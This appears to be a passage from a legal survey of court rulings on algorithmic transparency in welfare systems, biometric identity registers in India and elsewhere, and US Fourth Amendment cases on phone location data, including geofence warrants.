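Article 105(b) of the Spanish constitution requires parliament to regulate citizens' access to official files and records. Earlier case law had held that access is not a fundamental right, a category that enjoys special protection in Spain. The judges left that unchanged but held that access is a constitutional right, with a content of its own that neither parliament nor officials may ignore, and that rights to information, political participation and judicial protection partly depend on it. From this they derived a principle of "algorithmic transparency", under which public bodies that automate decisions must explain how their systems work. This may require access to the source code.

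The right is more durable because it is based on the constitution and not only on the transparency law. Parliament can still rewrite that law, but a blanket exemption for software would now invite a constitutional challenge. The Constitutional Court would decide that challenge and could disagree with the Supreme Court.

The judges decided Civio's request for BOSCO's code without settling when others can obtain the code of other programs. They stressed that BOSCO grants a social right, runs automatically, gives no reasons and belongs to the State, and that no independent authority supervised such programs. A court could rule differently on a system with only some of these features.

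Source code is most useful for checking a program like BOSCO, which applies a fixed set of legal rules. The code of a machine-learning system shows how engineers built and run the model, but the model's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from data. Checking it would require the trained model, information about the data and a way to run tests. In such a case, the French duty to explain an individual result could help a claimant more than access to the code.

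#### Colombia's ruling on a health app

Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the release of source code some months before the Spanish judgment. Its ruling T-067 of 2025 concerned CoronApp, a government app for reporting symptoms and tracing contacts during the pandemic. A researcher asked for the code, the agency that ran the app refused, and the lower courts upheld the refusal.

Colombian law requires an agency that withholds information to show that disclosure would cause a present, probable and specific harm. The Constitutional Court found that the agency had not shown this, and it too referred to algorithmic transparency. It had a stronger legal basis than the Spanish judges because access to public information is a fundamental right in Colombia, and people can enforce it through a fast-track procedure called the *tutela*. However, CoronApp did not award benefits, so the ruling gives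 less guidance on what a person refused benefits can demand.

### When nobody explains in time

The people who sued in Michigan had lost money, but the Colombian researcher and Civio had not. Releasing code to such requesters may expose errors for everyone's benefit, but it does not tell a particular household why the program refused it.

From 2013 to 2015 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. When records did not match, for instance because an employer had reported earnings differently, the system sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking after their benefits ended. If nobody replied in time, the system could record a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the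 debt. A later review of about 22,000 fully automated findings concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

The Michigan Supreme Court, the final authority on the state's constitution, ruled twice in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019 the agency argued that the claimants had sued too late, because the deadline ran from its fraud notices. The justices held that it ran from when the state took the money, which matters for anyone who learns of an automated decision only from a missing tax refund. In 2022 they held by four votes to three that people may claim damages from the state for violations of the constitution's due process guarantee. Without such damages, the agency would have had to return the money it wrongly took, but not compensate people for the evictions or bankruptcies that followed.

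The justices did not require the agency to explain its algorithm. A claimant can win such a case without knowing how the algorithm worked, by showing that the state took property without fair notice and a chance to be heard. This is often the most useful rule for people who cannot hire a programmer, though it usually helps only after the harm is done.

The courts ordered the release of code only in the Spanish and Colombian cases, where the requesters relied on a right of access to information and the state controlled the program. A dash in the table means the judges did not require or rule on the point.

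| Court and system | Statutory basis | Notice | Reasons | Source code | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Supreme Court, care hours (2017) | Proper rule-making procedure | To the public, before the rules change | — | — | — |
| Polish Constitutional Tribunal, profiles of the unemployed (2018) | A statute must set out the data | — | — | — | — |
| French Constitutional Council, decisions by algorithm alone (2018) | Rules set in advance under existing law | Decision must mention the algorithm | Detailed and intelligible | Main characteristics only | On appeal within the administration |
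| The Hague District Court, SyRI (2020) | Clarity of the law left open | Lack of notice counted against the State | Model must be open to checking | Disclosure of the models refused | Lack of independent prior review counted against the State |
| French Constitutional Council, university admissions (2020) | — | Published report after admissions close | To rejected applicants on request | Not required | Already in the law, and a reason for upholding it |
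| Slovak Constitutional Court, eKasa (2021) | Safeguards must be in the law | People must be able to learn of the assessment | Enough to contest an error | — | Independent supervision |
| Michigan Supreme Court, MiDAS (2022) | — | Before the state takes money | — | — | A chance to be heard |
| Colombian Constitutional Court, CoronApp (2025) | — | — | — | Required | — |
| Spanish Supreme Court, BOSCO (2025) | Program must match the eligibility rules | — | Their absence favoured disclosure | Required | — |

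## Biometric identity systems and the cost of exclusion

A household that BOSCO wrongly rejected could at least point to a legal rule that the program had misapplied. In a biometric identity system, a person who meets every condition for a benefit can still go without it because a machine in a shop fails to recognise a worn fingerprint. Judges who review such a system have to consider both the harm of the state collecting biometric data from nearly everyone and the harm to some of the people it means to help, who lose food or pensions.

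### How the system recognises a person

When a person enrols in India's Aadhaar system, an operator records their name, date of birth, gender and address, and takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. Software encrypts the data and sends it to a central database. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, then compares the newcomer with everyone already enrolled, a one-to-many search called de-duplication, to prevent anyone from obtaining a second number.

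Later checks are one-to-one. A customer at a ration shop, which sells subsidised grain, gives their identity number and presses a finger on a reader. The database compares the print only with the one stored under that number, and the shop receives a yes or a no.

De-duplication is the much harder task. The system has to distinguish the billionth person to enrol from almost a billion existing records. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, about 63 per cent of people enrolling at that stage would falsely match an existing record, and the authority might reject them as duplicates. Cutting that share to one in a thousand would require a false match rate of one in a trillion comparisons. This is why Aadhaar records ten fingerprints and two irises at enrolment, although a ration shop usually asks for one fingerprint.

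Verification fails in the opposite way, when the software does not match people with their own record. Age, manual work, injury and disability make this more likely. Aadhaar lets people without usable fingerprints or irises enrol under an exception, but *Aadhaar Failures* points out that it is not obvious how they should then identify themselves at the shop.

### One billion people at two failure rates

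Suppose one billion people each have to verify their identity once a month to collect food. The table uses two failure rates from the Aadhaar litigation. The petitioners derived the lower rate from the UIDAI's accuracy claims, and the higher rate is the UIDAI's own 2018 figure for government services.

| | 0.232 per cent fail | 12 per cent fail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries once | 2.32 million people refused | 120 million |
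| Everyone may try three times, and failures are random | about 12 people | 1.73 million |
| Everyone may try three times, but the same people always fail | 2.32 million | 120 million |

A second and third attempt eliminate almost all random failures, such as those from a dusty reader or a damp finger, but not failures caused by worn skin, which will affect the same labourer again next month. Real systems have both kinds, so the failure rate per attempt is a poor guide to how many people go home without grain.

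Small failure rates also add up over time. At 0.232 per cent, if failures are random and each person makes one attempt a month, about 27.5 million people would have at least one failed attempt in a year. Whether they still get that month's food depends almost entirely on whether the shopkeeper has another way to serve them.

### The Aadhaar judgment

In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), four of five judges of the Supreme Court of India upheld most of Aadhaar. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for himself and two others, and Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed in a separate opinion. Section 7 of the 2016 Aadhaar Act, the central provision, lets the government require an Aadhaar number from anyone claiming a subsidy, benefit or service paid for from central funds.

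| Question | Majority's answer |
|---|---|
| Does Aadhaar create a surveillance state? | No |
| Does the Act violate the right to privacy? | No |
| May the system cover children? | With a parent's consent, but schools may not demand a number for admission |
| Are the disputed provisions valid? | Most are, but the judges struck down or narrowed several |
| Does the Act respect limited government and constitutional trust? | Yes |
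| Could parliament pass it as a money bill? | Yes |
| Must taxpayers link the number to their tax records? | Yes |
| Must customers link it to their bank accounts? | No |
| Must they link it to their mobile phones? | No |
| Did officials breach the court's interim orders? | No |

#### The majority's proportionality reasoning

On surveillance, Sikri relied heavily on a slide presentation by the UIDAI's chief executive. The authority holds little information about each person, and the law forbids it from collecting details of religion, caste, income or health. When a shop sends a fingerprint, the authority does not learn the purpose or the location. The judges concluded that officials would find it very difficult to build a profile of anyone from the central database.

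The majority easily found the legality requirement met for the period after 2016, when the Act was in force. The project had run since 2009 without a statute, but the Act declared the earlier enrolments valid. The majority accepted this, reasoning that cancelling them would have forced people to enrol again. People who had enrolled before the Act could refuse consent and leave, though anyone who needed welfare would have to stay enrolled.

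The aim of getting benefits to the right people was legitimate. To show that the system was suitable, the government cited years of reports on theft and waste. Auditors had found 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states, and the government's Planning Commission had estimated in 2005 that almost 17 per cent of the grain was lost through cards for people who did not exist. On necessity, the majority found that no less restrictive measure would work equally well.

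In the final balancing step, the majority weighed a claimant's interest in controlling personal data against the same person's interest in having enough to eat, treating both as aspects of dignity. The judges thought that the data was minimal and the food vital, so they held that enrolment empowers poor people. The argument has force if fingerprinting is necessary to get the food to them. If a household could receive the same grain with a paper card and a photograph, it gives up its privacy without gaining any food to weigh against the loss.

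The petitioners' main factual objection was that failed checks would exclude people from benefits. With over a billion people enrolled, even a failure rate of 0.232 per cent would affect 2.76 million. The judges replied that the Attorney General had promised that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because of a failed check, and that a UIDAI circular of October 2017 provided for other proofs of identity. They added that some of the failures could have happened outside welfare, and that the studies the petitioners cited were disputed and untested, and so a poor basis for striking down an act of parliament.

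Sikri also argued that if the court shelved the project, the 99.76 per cent it served would suffer. This is the weakest of the answers, because most of those people had ration cards before Aadhaar and the petitioners were not asking the court to close the ration shops. The loss from ending compulsory fingerprint checks would have been any extra theft that followed.

#### What the majority struck down or narrowed

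Outside welfare, the judges applied the same test much more strictly:

- Companies lost the right to demand Aadhaar checks under a contract, because a contract is not a law and the power exposed people's biometric data to commercial exploitation.
- A rule that froze bank accounts not linked to Aadhaar was disproportionate and deprived people of their property.
- The order to link mobile numbers had no law behind it.
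- The UIDAI may keep records of identity checks for six months, instead of archiving them for five years.
- The judges read down the power to release a person's data by court order, so that the person must have a hearing first. They struck down the power of a single senior official to release data for national security, and suggested that a judge should take part.

The judges also limited section 7 to welfare paid from central funds, so it does not cover entrance examinations or earned benefits such as a civil servant's pension. As a result, a person with a bank account and a phone contract gained more from the ruling than a person who depends on subsidised rice.

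#### Chandrachud's dissent

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud would have struck down the Act, its rules and the scheme that preceded it. According to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, his central objection was that the Act had been passed as a money bill. The upper house of India's parliament can delay and amend ordinary bills, but it can only recommend changes to money bills, which concern taxing and spending. The Speaker of the lower house had certified the Aadhaar bill as a money bill. The majority accepted this because section 7 concerns public spending, and it treated the rest of the Act as incidental. Chandrachud called the use of a money bill a fraud on the constitution because the Act also set up an authority, created offences and let companies use the system.

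The two opinions differ on proportionality mainly over who has to prove what. Chandrachud held that the state had to show that less intrusive ways of identifying people would fail, and that it had not. A legitimate aim was not enough, because "ends do not justify means". He would not accept any failure rate in the delivery of welfare, reasoning that a constitutional right cannot depend on the chance that a biometric reader will work. He would have barred all use of the data for a year and then required its destruction unless parliament had passed a new law.

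Rejecting any system with a failure rate would also rule out paper cards, which excluded people who lost them or could not obtain them. His stronger argument is that the state should bear the burden of proof, because it designed the system and could measure who was turned away, while the petitioners had to rely on scattered surveys.

The judgment mostly still stands. In 2019 a different bench of the court doubted the money-bill reasoning and referred the point to seven judges. In January 2021 the court refused by four votes to one to reopen the case, with Chandrachud again dissenting.

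### The disputed failure figures

The judges had official figures other than the 99.76 per cent. According to The Quint, an Indian news site, the UIDAI's chief executive ended a presentation to the court in March 2018 with a slide on government services that showed a far higher failure rate. Chinmaya IAS's *The benefits being projected in Aadhaar's name are not backed by the data*, an article republished by a training institute, cites separate UIDAI submissions on irises and fingerprints.

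Two independent studies covered the same winter. Singh and Chhatre's *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (2019) analysed checks in the state's ration shops. The research firm IDinsight surveyed 2,947 rural households in 21 districts of three states (Omidyar Network, 2018). Moneylife reported the results in *20 lakh people from 3 states denied ration due to #Aadhaar*.

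| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 99.76 per cent success | "Biometric accuracy", as the UIDAI claimed and the majority accepted |
| 12 per cent failure in 2018, up from 3.6 per cent in 2013 | Identity checks for government services, UIDAI slide |
| 6 per cent failure for fingerprints, 8.54 per cent for irises | Identity checks, UIDAI submission |
| 2.5 per cent failure, and over 5 per cent in two districts | Identity checks in Andhra Pradesh ration shops, December 2017 |
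| 1.2 per cent excluded | Ration beneficiaries in Rajasthan who went without because a check failed |
| About 2 million people a month | Survey estimate for three states, counting every Aadhaar-related cause |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Many people who fail once succeed later, which would help explain how a failure rate of several per cent per check can shrink to about 1 per cent of people. But the majority took the figure most favourable to the government, did not explain in its passage on exclusion what "biometric accuracy" meant, and treated the figure as the share of beneficiaries who got their benefits. None of the other figures supports that reading.

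The survey also found that causes unrelated to Aadhaar, such as shops with no grain, excluded many more people. This helps the government's case against returning to the old system, but it should also make readers cautious about some figures that critics cited. Scroll.in reported that cardholders in Ranchi district, in the state of Jharkhand, received only 49 per cent of their grain after the checks became compulsory, and that only 45 per cent of beneficiaries in Rajasthan could buy rations. Neither figure separates the effect of failed fingerprints from that of empty shops or existing theft.

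Official records could have settled much of this, but a minister told parliament, in a reply published by the UIDAI, that the authority did not keep failure figures by state, month or scheme and that the Act did not require it to. The majority therefore faulted the petitioners for lacking data the government had chosen not to collect. *Questions of Fact* (2018), published by Ifri, a French institute of international relations, took the case as evidence of shortcomings in how India's Supreme Court reviews legislation.

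The October 2017 circular that the majority relied on as a safeguard followed the death of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl in Jharkhand. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* attributes her death to starvation after an Aadhaar-related failure cut off her family's rations. State officials blamed malaria. Chinmaya IAS attributes at least 25 later hunger deaths to disrupted rations and pensions, and reports little evidence that the exemptions worked in practice.

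### The randomised study in Jharkhand

While the court was hearing the case, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar were studying the introduction of fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops. The state let them randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts in ten districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, received the fingerprint readers. They compared the 87 sub-districts that got the readers first with the other 45. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups show the effect of the checks rather than of better roads or more honest officials.

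The compulsory checks did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing, and the average household needed somewhat more time and trips to collect its rations. About a quarter of households had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start, and these households received roughly 10 per cent less. Much of the theft seems not to have involved fake recipients. A dealer who gives a real customer four kilos can record five just as easily after checking a fingerprint.

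In mid-2017 the state began using data from the readers to work out how much grain each shop should have left over, and sent that much less the next month. Theft fell sharply. But many dealers had already sold the leftover grain, so they passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

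This evidence is better than anything the Indian judges had. It supports the government's belief that digital records can reduce corruption, but it weakens the majority's premise that verifying identity is what reduces it. It also undermines the way both sides counted exclusion. The petitioners had multiplied a sensor's error rate by the whole population and reached 2.76 million people for all of India. Exclusion came to more than half that number in a single state of some 35 million people, and a good part of it came from missing paperwork and smaller deliveries to shops, which a perfect fingerprint reader would not have prevented.

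The same economists had earlier found that biometric payment cards in Andhra Pradesh cut theft and sped up payments for workers and pensioners, without making benefits harder to get. Officials there could still pay people who had no card. In a later essay, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put safeguards first among their five suggestions for such programmes.

India's Supreme Court has since taken a different approach to exclusion. In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India* (2025), survivors of acid attacks could not pass identity checks that required them to blink at a camera, and a blind petitioner could not position his face without help. Two judges held that access to digital services is part of the right to life and ordered agencies to offer alternatives. They did not consider what share of customers the blink test excluded. The ruling concerns online identity checks at banks and other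 services and does not alter the 2018 judgment, but a person whose fingerprints cannot be read at a ration shop could use the same reasoning.

### Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico and Mauritius

#### Jamaica

Despite its name, the Supreme Court of Jamaica is a trial court. Its rulings can be appealed to the Court of Appeal and then to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. Julian Robinson, an opposition member of parliament, challenged the National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 before it took effect. The Attorney General replied that the claim was premature and, according to the court, called part of it "naked politics dressed up in the form of a right".

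Three judges unanimously struck down the whole of Jamaica's digital ID Act in April 2019. The Act required everyone in the country to register or face a criminal penalty, and it made the ID card necessary for government services. It also allowed for a central databank, although officials had not yet decided which biometric data to collect, according to Biometric Update's *Jamaica’s Constitutional Court strikes down national biometric system*. Digital Watch's *Supreme Court declares Jamaica Digital ID unconstitutional* reports that the judges saw the databank as more than a means of identification because the state could use it for surveillance.

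Chief Justice Bryan Sykes preferred Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case to the majority opinion. GISWatch, a digital-rights publication, notes that he gave considerable weight to compulsion backed by the threat of prison. The Attorney General answered that compulsory registration needs some sanction, which is true but does not explain why registration had to be compulsory.

#### Kenya

Kenya's High Court is also two levels below the Supreme Court, with appeals going first to the Court of Appeal (Cullen, 2020, *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*). The government created its biometric register, Huduma Namba, through an omnibus bill that amended many unrelated laws. Officials scanned the fingerprints and faces of nearly 40 million people in 2019, ABC News reported, citing local media.

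The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members often struggle to obtain identity papers, argued that Kenya's biometric register would make the problem worse. Adults needed an existing identity card to get the new number, so anyone whom officials had refused a card would be shut out of more services. In January 2020, the High Court of Kenya accepted in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020) that some people risked exclusion, but it did not strike down the register. It barred the collection of DNA and location coordinates as intrusive and unnecessary, and allowed the government to continue with the rest once it had an adequate legal framework. A data-protection act had come into force two months earlier, but there were no regulations under it.

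The government responded that it had already begun to produce the numbers, and the forum appealed, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*. In a second High Court ruling, the judge held that the new act covered data already collected, quashed the card launch and ordered an assessment of the privacy risks (Kenya Law, 2021). In May 2025 the High Court applied the same duty to a private company, Worldcoin, which had scanned Kenyans' irises in return for cryptocurrency, and ordered it to delete the data.

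#### Mexico

A 2021 Mexican law required mobile-phone companies to collect biometric data from every customer for a register that the telecoms regulator would run. Customers who refused would lose their line. The law was meant to help investigate extortion and kidnapping, which often involve anonymous phones. The national data-protection authority and a group of senators challenged the law directly, and a Supreme Court justice suspended it within months.

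In April 2022 the full court struck down the register. It found the aim legitimate but held that collecting every phone user's biometric data was not necessary in a democratic society, because investigators had less intrusive means. Criminals can also use stolen phones or foreign numbers, so the register would have been most complete for the people of least interest to the police. Mexico's congress has since abolished the authority that brought the case, and in 2025 it adopted a biometric population number.

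#### Mauritius

Three bodies considered Maharajah Madhewoo's complaint about the compulsory national identity card in Mauritius, which he refused to apply for after a 2013 reform put fingerprints on its chip. The Supreme Court of Mauritius, whose rulings can be appealed to the Privy Council, held in 2015 that taking fingerprints interfered with the constitution's protection of privacy. According to Biometric Update's *UN finds storing biometric data on Mauritius ID cards violates privacy*, the court accepted the interference "in the interests of public order" because fingerprints stop people from applying for several cards. But it rejected the indefinite storage of the prints in a central register because safeguards were inadequate.

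Madhewoo appealed against the part of the case he had lost. In *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius and another* (Hodge, 2016), the Privy Council, the apex court for Mauritius, dismissed the appeal, leaving the card in place without the central register.

He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a treaty on civil and political rights and whose findings do not bind national courts. He submitted expert evidence that someone could copy the card's data without touching the card or alerting its holder, according to JURIST's *UN rights body finds Mauritius ID card law contrary to right to privacy* (2021). The Committee found a violation because the state had not given sufficient guarantees that the data was secure, according to its *Mauritius* (2021). Two members dissented.

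### Why the rulings differ

| System | State of the system at the ruling | Compulsion | Storage | Data-protection law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2018 | Over a billion enrolled | For welfare and tax | Central | None | Largely upheld |
| Jamaica, 2019 | Not started | Everyone, with a criminal penalty | Central | None | Struck down |
| Kenya, 2020 | Nearly 40 million registered | Suspended by an interim order | Central | New, without regulations | Halted until rules existed |
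| Mexico, 2022 | Suspended before it started | Every mobile-phone user | Central | Yes | Struck down |
| Mauritius, 2015–16 | Cards in circulation | Every adult citizen | Card only, after the 2015 ruling | Yes | Card upheld |

The timing of the rulings fits the results best. The Jamaican and Mexican judges could strike down a whole system without taking a benefit or a document from anyone. The Indian majority expressly weighed the burden of enrolling people again, and the Kenyan judges left the data of 40 million people in place. Five cases can't prove this, and the two systems that fell were also among the most coercive. Still, a government that expects a challenge has a reason to enrol people quickly, and petitioners have a reason to seek an early suspension, as in Mexico.

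The judges gave more weight to whether the law required people to enrol than to whether people could refuse in practice. Jamaica's criminal penalty for not enrolling was an obvious ground for objection. India had no such penalty, so the majority could call enrolment voluntary while accepting that people who needed welfare had no choice. Yet a family that depends on subsidised grain is under more pressure to enrol than a wealthy Jamaican facing a fine.

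The Mauritian compromise depended on how fingerprints were stored, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has drawn a similar line. In 2024 it accepted two fingerprints on the chip of EU identity cards, partly because the regulation did not provide for a central database. It annulled the regulation for a procedural error but kept it in force until it could be replaced. Keeping prints only on the card protects people against a single enormous leak and against new uses of the data. But an office that deletes its copies can no longer search for people who have enrolled twice, which was the reason Mauritius gave for taking fingerprints. It can still confirm that the holder owns the card. Storing prints on the card also does nothing to reduce exclusion, since a worn finger fails against a chip as easily as against a database.

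Data-protection laws have done less than one might expect to decide whether biometric identity systems survive. India had no such law, but its system survived, and the court only recommended that parliament pass one. Mexico had a law and an authority to enforce it, and that authority brought the case that ended the register. In Kenya, the law determined the remedy because it gave judges a concrete step to order, a risk assessment by officials.

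The burden of proof explains much of the remaining difference between the Jamaican and Indian rulings. Under Jamaica's constitution, the state has to show that a limit on a right is justified, so gaps in the evidence counted against the government. The Indian majority treated the same kind of gap as a reason to defer to parliament.

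## United States criminal cases on location data, risk scores and face matching

In an American criminal case, the judge decides whether prosecutors may use particular evidence against one defendant, whereas judges reviewing an identity register have to consider everyone in it. Any wider rule about police technology is a by-product of the criminal case, and the defendant whose case produces the rule often gains nothing from it.

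### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures". If a police method is neither a search nor a seizure, the amendment does not restrict it, and officers may use it on anyone without giving a reason. To search for evidence of a crime, they normally need a warrant. Before issuing one, a magistrate must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce such evidence, and the warrant must specify what officers may search. American judges therefore first decide whether a method is a search or seizure at all, whereas Germany's constitutional judges grade police data analysis by its severity.

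Judges once asked mainly whether officers had trespassed on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a man's calls with a device fixed to the outside of a public phone booth. The US Supreme Court held that this was a search, although nobody had entered the booth. Since then, judges have asked whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, which requires that the person tried to keep something private and that society is prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

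The third-party doctrine is a large exception to Fourth Amendment protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give this information to a company and take the risk that the company will share it. In the 1970s this let police collect deposit slips and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant, but companies now also hold many people's messages, photographs and location records.

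### Carpenter v. United States

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), by five votes to four. Police suspected Timothy Carpenter of involvement in a string of shop robberies. Without a warrant, they obtained phone company records of the masts his phone had connected to, which placed him near the robberies. They had ordered one company to hand over seven days of records, and the other supplied 127 days, with an average of 101 location points a day.

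The majority held that obtaining seven days of phone location records is a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements at almost no cost, even if they suspected nobody at the time. It also reasoned that phone users do not share this information in any ordinary sense, because a phone creates the records whenever it connects to the network. The majority called its decision narrow and did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant, or whether they needed one for a "tower dump", a list of every phone that connected to a mast during a given period.

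Carpenter stayed in prison because a federal appeals court upheld his convictions in 2019 under the good-faith exception. Courts normally exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully, but this exception lets prosecutors use it if officers reasonably relied on a warrant, statute or precedent that later turned out to be invalid. The Supreme Court reasons that excluding evidence is worthwhile only if it deters police misconduct. In Carpenter's case, officers had relied on a federal statute that set a lower standard than probable cause. In *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, Tokson and Gentithes (2025) call the exception the most substantial obstacle for defendants whose rights police have violated.

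### How lower courts applied Carpenter

The majority in *Carpenter* gave lower courts several considerations but no formula for combining them. *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) analysed all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the ruling through March 2021. In 399 of them, judges applied it in substance to a dispute about a search.

Judges resolved 144 of the 399 cases, or 36.1 per cent, on good faith without deciding whether a search had taken place. Most of these concerned phone records that police had obtained without a warrant, the practice at issue in *Carpenter*. The share resolved on good faith was still about 30 per cent in 2020 and 2021, though one would expect such cases to be most common just after a ruling, when courts are still dealing with older investigations.

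In 217 judgments, the court decided whether there had been a search. Judges discussed at least one of the considerations from *Carpenter* in 129 of these. Across the sample, they most often mentioned the amount of data (116 decisions) and how revealing it was (93). For example, a federal appeals court held that using a hidden camera near a suspect's door was not a search, because it had recorded only four short clips in six hours. In 61 decisions, judges considered whether the person had disclosed the data automatically or by choice, and this counted against the defendant in 82.6 per cent of them. The number of people a technique affects had almost no influence, and several courts rejected it as a consideration, much as the English judges refused to multiply the effect of a face scan by the number of passers-by.

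These considerations correlated strongly with the results, but they may not have determined them. Tokson found that judges tended to discuss the considerations that supported their reasoning and ignore others, even some that pointed the same way. A judge could therefore have reached a decision first and then chosen the considerations that fitted it.

*The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (Tokson, 2022) is better evidence on whether lower courts obey a vague ruling. Almost no lower courts criticised *Carpenter* openly. In 29 of the 217 yes-or-no rulings (13.4 per cent), judges applied a strong form of the third-party doctrine that was hard to reconcile with the decision, and this share fell over time. State courts were more receptive to defendants' claims than federal courts, and the party of the president who appointed a judge made no difference. The broad standard therefore produced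 little open resistance and no partisan split. But it left lower courts to guess how much data the government could obtain without a warrant, and the Supreme Court took eight years to answer.

### The geofence around the credit union

Police identified Okello Chatrie after a credit union robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, through a geofence warrant that required Google to search its Location History records. These records logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the owner was not using it, and more than 500 million people had turned the feature on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Virginia warrant followed a three-step procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement officials.

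| Step | What Google gave the police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anonymous locations within 150 metres of the credit union, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after | 19 |
| 2 | Anonymous movements inside and outside the circle over two hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

Chatrie was one of the three. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it. At the second step, police also saw other people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

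The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. The federal appeals court in Richmond split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* that there had been a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the main opinion, which four others joined. She argued that everything that had troubled the court in *Carpenter* was at least as true of Location History. It placed a phone within about 20 metres, while the phone-mast records in *Carpenter* placed one within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile. It made about 720 entries a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. People also used it as a personal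 journal, to look up a restaurant or a holiday route.

The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private, and that Fourth Amendment protection has never depended on how much officers find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the house. A two-hour limit also does little to restrain police who can pick any two hours from a record of everyone's movements. The government's lawyer conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. The concession weakened the government's case because police cannot know where a phone has been before they see the data.

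The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History, so those who did had chosen to share their movements. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, often warned that a device would not "work correctly" without it, and did not mention in the prompt how often it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, so a rule that denied protection to anyone who opted in would protect only people who carried a phone without using it.

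Under this reasoning, judges can no longer cite the small amount of data taken or the user's agreement to an app's terms as grounds for finding that police obtained phone locations without a search. These were two of the considerations that lower courts had used most.

### What the justices left open

The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable at each of its three steps. Chatrie says that police had no probable cause at the first step to search the records of everyone near the building. At the later steps, the officers chose whom to examine more closely, and the warrant said only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list".

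Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional, because no magistrate supervised the officers' choices. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. On this view, police could probably keep using geofences if they returned to a magistrate before each step. The federal appeals court in New Orleans had gone much further in another case, ruling that geofence warrants are "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If that view prevails, no geofence warrant could be valid, however it is worded. The New Orleans judges still upheld the convictions in that case on good-faith grounds.

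Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the privacy test, which he thinks has no basis in the amendment's text and leaves too much to judges' imagination. He treated the location record as Chatrie's property, one of the "effects" the amendment protects. Google's terms called it the user's information, and the user could edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. A property test would give judges a firmer basis for decisions than society's expectations, but a company might weaken its customers' protection by rewriting its terms, unless a statute stopped it.

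#### Justice Alito's objections

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent began by complaining that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome. Because the officers had a warrant, Chatrie would have to defeat the good-faith exception by showing, for instance, that they had lied to the magistrate or that no reasonable officer could have relied on the warrant. The Supreme Court had declined to consider that exception when it took the case, so Alito thought the Court was only giving advice.

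Kagan replied that the appeals court could still reconsider good faith in light of the ruling. She added that, under the decision that created the exception, courts may settle the constitutional question first to guide officers. Alito is probably right about Chatrie. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the exception will almost certainly apply. But if courts always turned to good faith first, as they did in the 144 cases in Tokson's sample, police could keep using a new method without learning whether it was lawful.

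Alito also objected that the procedure was obsolete, because Google had moved Location History to users' own devices in July 2025. Police have also sent geofence warrants to Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber, but Google is the only company known to have responded. Many other apps collect locations. The UNC School of Government cites Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect customers' precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them.

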